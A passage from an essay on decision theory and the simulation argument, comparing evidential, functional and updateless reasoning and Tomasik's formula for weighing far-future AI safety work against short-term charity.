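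A functional theorist therefore asks which output of the procedure would have the best results, given that it will be the same wherever the procedure runs. Carlsmith's software twins can't make different choices, so the theorist ignores outcomes in which their choices differ and sends the million.

For an act *a*, an observation *x* and an outcome's value V, the three theories maximize these quantities:

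evidential: E(V | I do *a*, and I have seen *x*)

causal: E(V | do(I do *a*), and I have seen *x*)

functional: E(V | do(my procedure returns *a* when given *x*))

Here E is the expected value, and "do" means setting one thing and recalculating only what depends on it. The causal theorist sets a single physical act, while the functional theorist sets the output of the procedure, which changes the act of every instance that receives *x*.

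Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Fiona, a functional decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem. She is almost certain that she will take one box, and so 99% sure that the opaque box is full. She still doesn't take both, because when she imagines doing so, she imagines her decision procedure returning "both" and the predictor having foreseen it, so the box is probably empty. This reasoning holds however confident she is about what she will do. In the same way, simulated researchers who fully understand their own motives can still ask what would follow, in both the simulation and the original civilization, if their procedure rejected safety work. The tickle defense weakens the evidential reason for safety work, but not the functional one.

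Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think David Lewis was right to accuse evidential theorists of managing the news, but they think Newcomb's problem doesn't show this. Functional decision theory, like evidential decision theory, recommends taking only one box in that problem.

### Agreement without a shared procedure

Evidential and functional decision theory disagree when choices match for some reason other than a shared computation. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a hypothetical lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. The lesion does not compute the smoker's decision, so a functional theorist who enjoys smoking would smoke.

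In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. It predicts better than chance without running or modeling anybody's reasoning. On the most natural reading, a functional theorist treats the correlation as merely statistical and takes both boxes. MacAskill counts this against the theory, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. One reply in the comments is that taking both may be right in such cases. Another is that some Scots may share a reason for their choice, such as a fairy tale they all read as children, and would then change their minds together.

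A similar case can arise with simulations. Suppose the simulators know only whether the original people were cautious or reckless. They copy that temperament into their simulated people and invent the rest of their minds. The two temperaments are equally likely, and in both worlds cautious people choose safety 80% of the time and reckless people 20%. If you don't know your own temperament, choosing safety raises the chance that your counterpart did from 32% to 68%, so *r* is 0.36. With one original and 1,000 simulated instances, an evidential theorist credits safety work with about 36% of its value in base reality. A functional theorist credits it with about 0.1%, as a causal theorist does.

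The functional argument therefore works only if the simulators reproduce how people reason, not just the results of that reasoning. This makes it narrower than the evidential argument but harder to undermine by introspection.

### What "I" refers to

The shared procedure can be much smaller than a person. Soares argued this in his notes to Carlsmith, using the example of a predictor called Omicron that can't tell what you would draw on a whiteboard but can easily predict whether you will take one box. Omicron has captured how you solve simple decision problems and little else about you.

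Two people who recognize the same simple game can do the same calculation and act alike. But if each had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, their pictures would not match, because a drawing depends on everything else in their minds.

Carlsmith replied that if a squid-person ten light-years away ran his decision procedure, he would still feel that "I" was controlling "something else". Soares answered that neither would control the other, since the procedure they share controls both. In Soares's view, "I" refers to several places at once only when there are exact copies of the whole brain.

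So an original researcher with different books on the shelf may still share the relevant procedure. But Soares says that people who are torn about a decision bring much more of their personality to it. For many people, choosing a career in AI safety is probably more like the drawing than the simple game.

### Choosing a policy

Functional decision theory defines which instances an agent chooses for. Under updateless decision theory, the agent also compares policies, which are rules that assign an act to every possible observation, using the probabilities it had before observing anything. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), this was the first of two ideas behind the theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The paper argues that agents who choose policies this way do at least as well as agents who update first, because a policy can include responding to the evidence whenever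 that is best.

A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) shows the difference. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that it is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Showing a Low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is High, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a High card, or 50 cents per round on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents every time. The better policy is therefore to hide even a Low card, although showing it would save her 25 cents in that round.

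Choosing from a prior standpoint doesn't by itself link separate instances. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) pairs each of evidential, causal and functional decision theory with updating and with not updating, giving six theories. In its classification, an updateless causal theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem but still defects against a twin. The correlation argument depends on both the prior standpoint and the link between instances. Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred version of functional decision theory has both, since it also chooses policies.

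Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) applies the same approach to people who don't know which instance they are. Its main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of one half or one third when she wakes.

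Armstrong asks instead what she should pay for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails, when she gets the same offer at every awakening. If she pays £*x* and cares about the total, her expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*,

so she should pay up to two thirds of a pound. If she cares about the average result per awakening, it is

½ × (1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = ½ − *x*,

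so she should stop at 50 pence. Neither calculation uses a probability that today is Monday. Both need only the chance of each coin toss and a view about how much the other awakenings matter.

Simulated people can treat their own position in the same way. The best policy applies to every instance that can't tell where it is, so no instance has to work out whether it is simulated before choosing. The relevant probabilities are those of whole histories, such as one in which the original survives and runs simulations. Tomasik came round to this view in 2015 and added a note to *Anthropics without Reference Classes* that most of the essay's earlier reasoning was partly confused.

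Armstrong extends the method to people who aren't quite identical. Suppose each Beauty has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence extra because she likes its color. If both assume that they will decide alike, they will do so at any price below two thirds of a pound or more than 5 pence above it. At prices in between, the same assumption would lead Beauties with different tastes to decide differently. Small differences between simulated and original people may likewise make no difference when the case for caution is strong, but matter when it is finely balanced. Armstrong leaves aside decisions that are only probably linked, as those of a simulation and its original usually are.

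### When the copies depend on the original

Wei Dai compared the way that simulations depend on the original's decision to the problem of the absent-minded driver.

The driver's way home passes two exits that look the same, and at the second the driver can't remember having passed the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If the driver goes straight on with probability *s* at each exit, the average result is

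4*s*(1 − *s*) + *s*².

This is highest at *s* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The driver can't use the chance of being at the second exit to choose *s*, because that chance depends on *s* and is zero for a driver who always takes the first exit.

The original's choice about AI is like the first exit, and the choices of simulated people are like the second. Vladimir Nesov makes the same point in a comment on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), with an example of five numbered rooms. The copies inside all write the same whole number on their blackboards, and a room is occupied only if its number is within one of the number they write. If they write 7, all the rooms are empty.

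Suppose the original civilization has a 50% chance of surviving if its people make an effort on AI safety and a 40% chance if they don't. Survival brings a future worth 1 billion units. The effort costs each instance 1 unit, counting each civilization as one instance. If the original survives, it runs *M* simulations, in which the effort achieves nothing locally. All instances choose alike, and for now the simulated lives have no value apart from the cost of effort. The expected values are

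effort: 0.5 × (1 billion) − 1 − 0.5*M*

no effort: 0.4 × (1 billion).

Effort is better if 0.1 billion is greater than 1 + 0.5*M*, which is true unless there are more than about 200 million simulations. With a thousand simulations, all the effort together takes about 501 units on average and gains 100 million.

The simulated lives may also be worth something in themselves. If each simulated instance adds *v* units before we subtract the burden of its effort, making survival more likely adds 0.1*Mv* to the case for effort. If *v* is greater than 5, additional simulations strengthen the case. If the simulated lives are miserable, *v* is negative and the limit on *M* is lower.

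Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case where this reasoning has a less welcome result. You are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, you might not exist, and you would rather exist in misery than not at all. The theory therefore recommends having the child, and its followers live worse lives than causal decision theorists do.

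This seems a serious objection to working on AI safety in order to have been simulated. It is a weaker objection to the survival example, where the value comes from the original civilization's future and nobody has to care about their own existence.

### Counting copies once

An agent can account for its simulated instances through the probability that it is one of them or through the consequences of choosing for all of them, but doing both leads to bad decisions.

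The absent-minded driver can make this mistake. With *s* = 2/3, the driver reaches the second exit on two trips out of three, so an exit the driver arrives at has a 60% chance of being the first. If the driver uses that figure and treats the choice as settling what happens at both exits, the best *s* seems to be 1/3. Switching to 1/3 lowers the average result from 4/3 to 1.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses a similar case from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. You think a mathematical statement is as likely to be true as false. A calculator that is right 99% of the time says it is true. Someone offers you a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. That is plainly a bad bet at 99% confidence. But suppose *N* copies of you across the universe each consult a calculator, and you care about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 0.99*N*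 of them see "true" and win. If it is false, only 0.01*N* see "true" and lose. Using your updated confidence of 99%, you would expect a total of

0.99 × 0.99*N* × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01*N* × $1,000 = about $0.88*N*.

This counts the calculator's reliability twice, once in your confidence and again in the number of copies who bet with you. If you use the original 50% and count the copies, you expect to lose about $4.50*N*, so you decline the bet.

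In the survival example, the mistake would lead people to give up far too soon. Someone who treats their own existence as evidence of a world full of simulations becomes almost certain that the original survived. For large *M*, they would estimate that effort raises the chance of survival by only about 0.5/*M*, when it actually raises it by 0.1. If they also count the burden of that effort on every simulated instance, it no longer seems worth making above about 22,000 simulations.

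| Where the simulations count | Effort looks worthwhile up to about |
|---|---|
| Only in the consequences | 200 million simulations |
| Only in the probability of being the original | 200 million simulations |
| In both | 22,000 simulations |

The middle row describes a causal theorist who expects everyone to make the effort and weighs only the future and the burden on themselves. Their chance of being the original is 1/(1 + 0.5*M*), and multiplying it by 100 million gives the same limit as the policy calculation. Armstrong notes that different combinations of decision theory and probability often lead to the same act.

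*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* nevertheless defends people who count copies in both their beliefs and their decisions. A standard objection is that Beauty can then be certain to lose money. On Sunday she accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each awakening she accepts another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails, with a few cents added to make every bet attractive. She loses about $5 either way. The defense is that she could have committed on Sunday to refusing the later bets. If she didn't, then on waking she has reason to think tails more likely, and her beliefs about a coin shouldn't depend on her decision theory or on how much she cares about her other awakenings.

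That point is reasonable as a claim about belief, but it is much less attractive as advice about AI safety. With 100,000 simulations, following it would mean every instance gives up an expected gain of nearly 100 million units.

### When the outcome seems settled

Evidential theorists stop working on safety once they know whether the original humanity survived. Updateless theorists stop only if that is part of the best policy, which depends on who could learn this.

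Suppose an argument convinces people that they are in a simulation run by descendants of the original humanity, which must therefore have survived. If the argument uses only what the original people also knew, it would convince them too, and they would be wrong. If everyone who finds it convincing stops working on AI safety, the original people stop too, and their chance of survival falls from 50% to 40%, so the best policy is to keep working.

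This is like a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and you can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares say you should still leave the thousand, because people who would take both nearly always find the million missing.

Even an updateless theorist would stop working after receiving news that only simulated people can receive. If the simulators write their names across the sky, a policy of "work unless that happens" leaves the original's effort unchanged and spares every simulated instance the work. In an intermediate case, the original might see the same message because of a hoax or a delusion. With a thousand simulations, ignoring the message loses 500 units on average, which is worthwhile if the original has more than about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being fooled.

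Ignoring what you have learned can lead to terrible outcomes in particular cases. In MacAskill's example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right one is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor, which makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated you and left a note saying that it predicted you would take the right box, so it put the bomb in the left one. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, functional decision theory recommends the left box even though you will burn to death, because if your decision procedure returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have put no bomb there. MacAskill thinks any sensible theory should choose the better outcome when no uncertainty remains.

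A defender replies in the comments that this objection is like a gambler complaining about a good bet after losing it. A policy of taking the left box saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion. In his notes to Carlsmith, Soares denies that his theory passes up guaranteed gains. He thinks the disagreement is about what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise.

Another comment points out that if the predictor's simulation also saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. Someone who cared only about themselves would take the right box, because the choice matters to them only if they are real. Updateless decision theory can't express this selfishness, since it requires instances to care about each other. It likewise requires a simulated person who works for the original's future to care about the original.

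The gambler reply seems right about which policy to adopt in advance, but nobody chose a policy about simulations before being born. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* finds no reason to keep acting for a world you now know isn't real, unless you have committed yourself to doing so. Carlsmith doesn't think that giving up a guaranteed gain is a decisive objection to following a policy, but finds it extremely unclear how much one should pretend not to know. *Embedded Agency* says that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

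The survival example avoids these difficulties by stating the probabilities at the start. A real person would have to choose them, and someone who assigned a very low prior probability to originals like us would get a different answer.

### Which procedure, and what depends on it

Functional decision theory also requires people to imagine something impossible. If a procedure returns "safety" for a given input, that is a mathematical fact, so asking what would happen if it returned something else is like asking what would happen if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such questions and call this the theory's main drawback.

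Schwarz, who reviewed their paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, explains the problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Mathematicians who suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction from it. If supposing that the procedure gives a different output works the same way, then anything would follow, including a box that is both full and empty. It is also unclear what to hold fixed, such as whether a procedure that gave a different answer about AI safety would also give different answers about everything else.

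MacAskill calls the theory a promissory note until someone provides the missing account. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), a later defense published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, also relies on subjunctive dependence.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people reason competently about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its being false may be a contradiction. The defender in MacAskill's comments adds that causal theorists also have to start with a given account of what causes what. A less ambitious answer is to compare policies within a model that specifies which instances follow them. The survival example does this, and its sums can be checked without reasoning about mathematical impossibilities. But the model assumes that the original is among those instances, which a theory of subjunctive dependence ought to establish.

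MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which procedure a brain runs. His example is a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every answer where ours has none, and omits it where ours has one. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the machine computes something different from ours, but if it means "positive," the machine does the same sums in another notation. The physical process is the same either way. Even part of the US economy might count as running your decision procedure under a strange enough interpretation.

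The defender answers that we need facts about computation anyway, for instance to say whether a being is suffering. This reply is especially strong here, because anyone who worries about living in an ancestor simulation already accepts that a computer can produce a conscious person by running the right computation. They can hardly object that no computer ever runs what a brain runs. But that doesn't tell us whether two people who reason somewhat differently about AI share a procedure, and a small difference might abruptly change the theory's advice. The defender notes that causal theorists face abrupt changes too, when a small difference alters what causes what. A theory that gave partial weight to partly shared reasoning would avoid the abrupt change, but nobody has worked one out.

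### The device that reveals the answer

The device from the 2010 thread, which will tell you at midnight whether you are simulated, is a test of whether choosing for all your instances gives a complete answer. In this version, the payoffs are still 1 unit of pleasure for each simulated instance and 10 units of pain for the original, but there is only a 50% chance that the original survives and runs 1,000 simulations. Otherwise there are no simulations. Before midnight, no instance can tell whether it is simulated, so all of them must follow the same policy.

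If you care about the total across all instances, connecting the devices gains 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490 units. If you care about the average per instance, connecting them loses about 4.5 units, because in the half of cases with no simulations, the average is the original's full 10 units of pain. Armstrong would say that the two answers reflect different values and that no further fact about where you are would settle the matter.

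After midnight, the policy for safety work can change as well. People who read "original" should make the effort, and those who read "simulated" can stop. The total loss from the effort is then only 1 unit, against an expected gain of 100 million, so it would be worth making however many simulations there were.

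## How much the link is worth compared with helping people now

When a simulated person pays for malaria nets, the people who sleep under them are better off. Every instance of that person who makes the same choice does the same good in its own world. The link between instances therefore multiplies the value of short-term help as well as restoring the value of safety work. Safety work can keep all the value it had before anyone thought of simulations and still lose its advantage, because short-term help is now worth so much more.

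### The early calculation

Tomasik first put numbers on this in a comment on Jonah Sinick's *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism* (2013). Suppose the future holds *N* times as many people as are alive today, and a fraction *f* of them are simulated people who believe they live in our period. There are then *Nf* simulated people for every person in the original population. Future experience may be more intense than ours by a factor *i*. The discount *e*, a number well below 1, represents how much harder it is to have the effect you intend on the far future than on the near future.

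Suppose that nobody's choice matches anybody else's. Short-term help then benefits one population, so its value is 1. Far-future work benefits *N* populations at intensity *i* and discount *e*, but only if you are an original, which has a probability of about 1/(*Nf*). Its expected value is

*Nie* / (*Nf*) = *ie*/*f*.

Now suppose that all instances choose alike. Short-term help benefits about *Nf* populations, because every instance gives it. Far-future work is worth *Nie*, because the original is sure to do it too. The ratio of far-future to short-term value is again *ie*/*f*.

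Tomasik's sample values were *f* = 10⁻⁴, *i* = 10² and *e* = 10⁻⁶, which make the ratio exactly 1. The table adds an arbitrary *N* of 10²⁰ to show what happens to each kind of work.

| | Far-future work | Short-term help | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulations | 10¹⁶ | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Simulations, no matching | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Simulations, full matching | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 1 |

Matching restores the whole value of far-future work but none of its lead.

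Partial matching doesn't change the ratio between the two either. Suppose there are *M* simulated instances for every original, and *r* is the same between any two instances. An evidential theorist multiplies the value of short-term help by 1 + *Mr*, and the value far-future work has in base reality by (1 + *Mr*)/(*M* + 1). The shared factor 1 + *Mr* cancels. In the earlier example with 1,000 simulated instances, safety work was worth 1,000 units in base reality and short-term help was worth 5 units anywhere. With an *r* of 0.5, safety work is worth about 500 units and short-term help 2,505, so the ratio is still one to five, as it was with full matching and with none.

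The cancellation fails if simulated people match each other better than they match the original. If *r* is 0.5 among the simulated people but only 0.25 between them and the original, the value of safety work falls to about 250 units while that of short-term help stays near 2,500. Doubts about whether the simulators copied our reasoning faithfully therefore weaken the case for safety work in particular, unless they also give reason to expect a weaker match among the simulated people.

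Short-term help has its own weakness, because the people you mean to help may not exist. Hanson pointed out that if you live in a small simulation, there may be no Ethiopia whose poor you could help. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik notes that the computing power for one simulation of everyone on Earth could run about seven billion simulations of a single mind. He doubts that single-mind simulations should worry us much. Simulators who wanted only you are probably rare, and faking your friends convincingly is hard without simulating them, and then their friends. He guesses that most accurate simulations contain everyone alive at the time. The remaining doubt is a slight reason to favor helping people you can see.

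### Tomasik's published formula

The essay replaces the early calculation with a more careful one. If *L* is the value of far-future work and *S* the value of short-term help, then

*L*/*S* = *TD* / (*E*/*N* + *F*).

- *E* is the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two, including that of animals. The unit is a year of typical human experience.
- *N* is the amount of experience, in the same unit, in all the computations that an average civilization will run if it is now on the verge of colonizing space.
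- *T* is how much more it matters to influence a unit of that future experience than a unit of present experience, because it may be more intense and easier to control.
- *D* is the discount for the difficulty of steering the far future.
- *F* is the share of all those computations that goes to detailed simulations of planets on the verge of colonizing space.

The formula is easiest to understand for one original civilization and its share of the simulations. Far-future work by the original is worth *NTD*. Short-term help affects the original planet's *E* years of experience and another *NF* years on simulated planets. Dividing *NTD* by *E* + *NF* gives the formula. *T*, *D* and *F* correspond to *i*, *e* and *f*, and *E*/*N* represents the original population, which the early calculation rounded to zero.

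Tomasik puts *E*/*N* at perhaps less than 10⁻³⁰. Unless *F* is nearly that small, the ratio is about *TD*/*F*, and the size of the future drops out. His estimates are *T* = 10⁴, *D* = 10⁻³ and *F* = 10⁻⁶, so

*L*/*S* ≈ 10⁴ × 10⁻³ / 10⁻⁶ = 10⁷.

By this estimate, far-future work is ten million times as valuable as short-term help. If there were no simulations, the same *T* and *D* would make it at least 10³¹ times as valuable.

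All three inputs are guesses. For *T*, Tomasik supposes that 0.01% of future experience might be 10⁸ times as intense as ours. For *F*, he supposes that one part in 10,000 of all computation goes to ancestor simulations, and 1% of that to our period. He thinks one part in 10,000 is probably too high, but he wants an average over the possibilities, and a 0.05% chance that our successors devote a fifth of their computing to such simulations is enough to give that average.

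*D* combines two discounts. You might be 75% confident that a project will help animals in the next few years, which is 50 percentage points more than the 25% chance that it harms them. For the far future, you might be only 53% confident, which shrinks the margin to 6 points, roughly a tenth as much. Tomasik then discounts by another factor of 100 because later generations, or the AI systems they build, may not keep the values we try to pass on.

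The early comment's sample values gave a ratio of 1, and the essay's give ten million. Without any new measurements, Tomasik raised the intensity by a factor of 100 and the discount by a factor of 1,000, and lowered the share of simulations by a factor of 100. The table shows how much the ratio changes with other guesses.

| *T* | *D* | *F* | *L*/*S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ |
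| 10⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ (Tomasik's estimates) | 10⁷ |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 1,000 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | ½ | 0.002 |

In the last row, half of all future experience belongs to people and animals in simulations of periods like ours. Their experience is no more intense than ours, so *T* can hardly be 10⁴ as well. The inputs are therefore not independent, and a very high *F* weakens the case for far-future work both directly and by lowering *T*.

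The formula depends on the number of simulations, and the probability of being simulated is a poor guide to that number. If there are *NF*/*E* simulated planets for every original, the lead of far-future work over helping people now shrinks in proportion to that ratio. A thousand simulations per original would make you 99.9% sure of being simulated, but would reduce a lead of 10³¹ only to about 10²⁸. Tomasik's *F* implies some 10²⁴ simulations per original. So someone can be nearly certain that we are simulated and still think the far future matters overwhelmingly more, provided the number of simulations per original is closer to a thousand than to 10²⁴.

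### How small is *F*?

One participant on the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective altruism, thought an *F* of 10⁻⁶ was far too high. They argued that if the future is worth 10³⁰ times as much as this century, nearly all simulated experience should also be of that future rather than of planets like ours, so *F* should be about as small as *E*/*N*. There would then be about one simulation of us per original, and saving a life here would save roughly one more elsewhere. If *F* were 10⁻¹⁶, saving a life here would save 10¹⁴ more.

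This position is coherent, but it amounts to denying that we are probably simulated, because with one simulation per original, the odds are even. It can't reassure someone who already accepts that simulated people vastly outnumber originals, though such a person may still favor a small *F*.

Tomasik thinks it's unreasonable to be confident that *F* is so tiny. Even if science needs few ancestor simulations, some civilizations may value them for their own sake. He suspects that at least one person alive today would, and he guesses that *F* is unlikely to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁰. At 10⁻²⁰, the far future still leads by a factor of 10²¹. But if there is even a 1% chance that *F* is 10⁻⁶, its expected value is at least 10⁻⁸, and the lead is no more than about 10⁹. Low guesses for *F* therefore hardly affect the result unless they are held with great confidence.

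A second participant relied on the stakes argument, applying it to long simulations as well as unsimulated worlds. On this view, Tomasik's result also requires that simulations be disproportionately short and that our choices be linked to those of people in other worlds. The link makes all good works more valuable, but it favors short-term help if most people who choose as we do are in short-lived worlds.

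Whether the link is necessary depends on how you divide your confidence between there being no simulations and there being many. For example, you could use Tomasik's *T* and *D* and assign a 50% chance to there being no simulations and a 50% chance to there being 10²⁴ per original.

- If you choose for all your instances, far-future work is worth 10³¹ and short-term help 5 × 10²³ on average. The lead is 2 × 10⁷.
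- If you think of yourself as one person and stay 50% confident of being an original in a world without simulations, far-future work is worth about 5 × 10³⁰ and short-term help 1. The lead is nearly intact.
- If you think of yourself as one person but weight the possibilities by how many people like you they contain, as in Thomas's example of the skeptic, your chance of being an original falls to 2 × 10⁻²⁴. The lead is 2 × 10⁷ again.

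So the second participant is right about people who reason in the second way, such as Vassar's Napoleon. But a causal theorist who follows Thomas reaches Tomasik's result without any link between worlds.

The assumption about length is harder to avoid. Tomasik considers a base reality that runs two long simulations, each a fifth of its size. Far-future work then affects one full future and two smaller ones, together worth 1.4 times as much as the full one alone. *F* becomes tiny, because planets like ours make up a very small part of any long history. He replies that long simulations would probably contain civilizations that run short ones, and that most of our instances would then be in the short ones. That is plausible, but it replaces the assumption about length with another guess about simulators.

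A third participant thought that *F* is practically undefined and should not guide anyone's behavior. Most human simulations so far are computer games, so the typical simulated being may be something like a zergling, an insect-like creature from the game *StarCraft*. A zergling could infer almost nothing about our motives from its surroundings, and we may be able to infer just as little about the motives of our simulators.

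Ignorance on that scale makes a precise ratio meaningless, but it doesn't justify treating *F* as zero, which would also be a confident claim about simulators. The first participant, who had explained the formula to the others, gives all their donations to a fund that mostly supports AI safety work.

### Where AI safety falls

Tomasik's standard examples have little to do with AI. His short-term example is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there. His far-future example is spreading the idea that simulating ecosystems in detail is wrong because the simulated animals would suffer. He chose *D* with value-spreading projects in mind, and he allows a milder discount for preventing extinction. New values can fade or mutate over the centuries, but the benefit of preventing extinction doesn't depend on later generations remembering the work. If that removes the factor-of-100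 discount for later generations, *D* rises to 0.1 and the far future's lead rises to 10⁹.

The discount shouldn't disappear entirely, because a civilization that survives this century may die in the next. Suppose that after a civilization narrowly escapes one disaster, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that another destroys it. The escape then gains about 1,000 years on average, however long the future could have been. If the future could have lasted a billion years, with its value spread evenly over them, that is a millionth of the total, and a lead of 10⁹ shrinks to 1,000. Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* examines this kind of worry without appealing to simulations, by considering whether effects on the far future are so hard to predict that near-term considerations mainly determine what our acts are worth.

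Advanced AI could also make the future easier to steer. A reader of Tomasik's early comment found its heavy discount hard to reconcile with his view that a single dominant power might emerge and keep its values fixed. The cases in which our influence lasts contribute most of the average value of *D*. If there is a 10% chance that the first powerful AI systems settle the future's values for good, and *D* is 0.1 in that case, then *D* is at least 0.01 overall, ten times Tomasik's figure.

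All this assumes that the future is worth having. Tomasik is a negative utilitarian, so he puts reducing suffering first, and he would probably prefer that nobody colonize space. For him, preventing extinction could make *L* negative, but safety work that stopped an AI from creating vast numbers of suffering minds would be valuable.

AI safety work also differs from most far-future projects because it could save people alive today, who would die in an AI catastrophe within the next few decades. Suppose a sum of money could either save 1,000 lives today or reduce the chance that AI kills everybody in 20 years by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the second option saves 8,000 lives on average. If we live in a simulation that will end in 25 years, those 8,000 people gain five years each, or 40,000 years of life in total. The 1,000 people saved today gain 25 years each, or 25,000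 in total, so safety work is the better choice even without a far future.

If the simulation stops in year 20, just as the catastrophe would have begun, safety work gains nothing and saving lives today gains 20,000 years of life. With these invented numbers, the simulation has to run for about three years past that point before safety work gains more. Simulators who care about the run-up to advanced AI may have no interest in what follows, so they may stop the run too early for that. The comparison also depends on how much a given sum can reduce the risk. If the reduction is only one in 100 million, it saves 80 lives on average, and in a short simulation saving lives today is clearly better.

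Matching multiplies these benefits just as it multiplies the benefits of malaria nets, and a causal theorist can count the local ones without believing in any link. So someone deciding between AI safety and short-term help is comparing *L* plus some multiple of *S* with *S* alone. That multiple may be close to zero or greater than one. For research on risks that could arrive within a few years, this argument seems a stronger defense than the formula because it doesn't require estimating how many simulations there are.

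Tomasik favors a mixture of short-term work, far-future work and research into which matters more. He adds that someone who simply maximized expected value would probably still do mostly far-future work.

### Do duplicate lives count in full?

The claim that simulations multiply the value of short-term help assumes that helping a person in a million simulations is a million times as good as helping that person once. Wei Dai questioned this assumption in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. In the thought experiment, you learn that all humans live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in sync. The organization that maintains them is almost out of money. It can either shut down 99 copies and keep the last one running until the end of the universe, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. Both options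 preserve one copy on average, so a utilitarian who adds up lives should be indifferent. Wei Dai would choose to keep one copy for certain, and takes this to show that extra identical copies add little value.

One commenter attributed the preference to ordinary risk aversion. Another replied that people avoid risks with money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last. Justifying similar caution about copies would require assuming that later copies are worth less, which is the point in dispute. A third commenter changed the case so that somebody else is certain to keep another 50 copies running. The gamble can then no longer end everything, and indifference looks more reasonable. This suggests that people's answers to the original case partly reflect their dread of total extinction as well as the value they place on a duplicate.

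Suffering is a clearer test of whether duplicates count, and intuitions about it conflict. One commenter thought that torturing 50 identical minds would be no worse than torturing one, since the other 49 add no new experience. Bostrom has argued the opposite in a passage that Tomasik quotes. In an infinite universe, every possible state of a human brain probably already exists somewhere, whatever we do. If duplicates added nothing, we could never cause any pain or pleasure, which is absurd.

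If duplicates add nothing and the far future contains varied minds, the value of short-term help falls from about 10²⁴ to 1 on Tomasik's figures, and the far future regains its full advantage. If the far future is just as repetitive, the value of both kinds of work falls by the same factor and the ratio stays at 10⁷. Tomasik thinks some future civilizations might deliberately make each mind different, which would favor far-future work for people who discount duplicates.

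But choices can be linked without the lives being duplicates. Two people can make the same decision about charity for the same reasons, while they and the people they help have different memories, families and illnesses. Separate simulations would probably differ in many of these details, and it is hard to believe that a death matters less because somebody similar dies elsewhere. Tomasik gives the example of identical twins with very similar lives who die in the same horrible way. Few people would say that this is less bad than the deaths of two strangers. So discounting duplicates greatly reduces the value of short-term help in faithful replays of history, but reduces it much less in reruns whose details differ.

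### A penalty for being hard to find

Another way to discount simulated lives is to give people less moral weight the more information it takes to specify them. The measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that picks out a given thing. In Tomasik's rough illustration, you might specify an original human by naming the planet where a civilization began and the person's place in the order of births. For a simulated human, you would also have to say which simulation they are in and which part of which computer is running it.

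In the usual form of this idea, each extra bit of description halves a person's weight. Picking out one simulation from about a thousand takes ten bits, so each simulated person has about 1/1,024 of the weight of an original. A thousand simulated neighbors together count for about as much as one original neighbor. The same holds for any number of simulations, because each simulated person's weight falls in proportion to that number. Including the simulations would therefore at most about double the value of short-term help.

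Anyone who adopts this penalty to escape the simulation problem also has to give up the astronomical stakes that made safety work look so important, because the penalty applies to future people too. People in a population 10³⁰ times the size of ours each take about 100 more bits to describe, which reduces the weight of each by a factor of about 10³⁰. All of them together would count for about as much as the people alive today. With Tomasik's *T* and *D*, far-future work would then be worth only about five times as much as short-term help. The exact figure means little, because a few bits more or less in the description of either group would change it severalfold. Tomasik leaves the net effect open, noting only that the penalty reduces the importance of the far future as well.

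### Wei Dai's change of mind

In 2010 Wei Dai had advised people who care most about far-reaching consequences to act mostly as if the original were their only copy. About fifteen years later, around 2025, Wei Dai reported having moved a long way from that position. Influence through copies in simulations and influence through copies in base universes now seemed about equally important, for four reasons:

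1. Some universes probably have vastly more computing power than ours, so there may be many more simulations of us than Wei Dai had thought.
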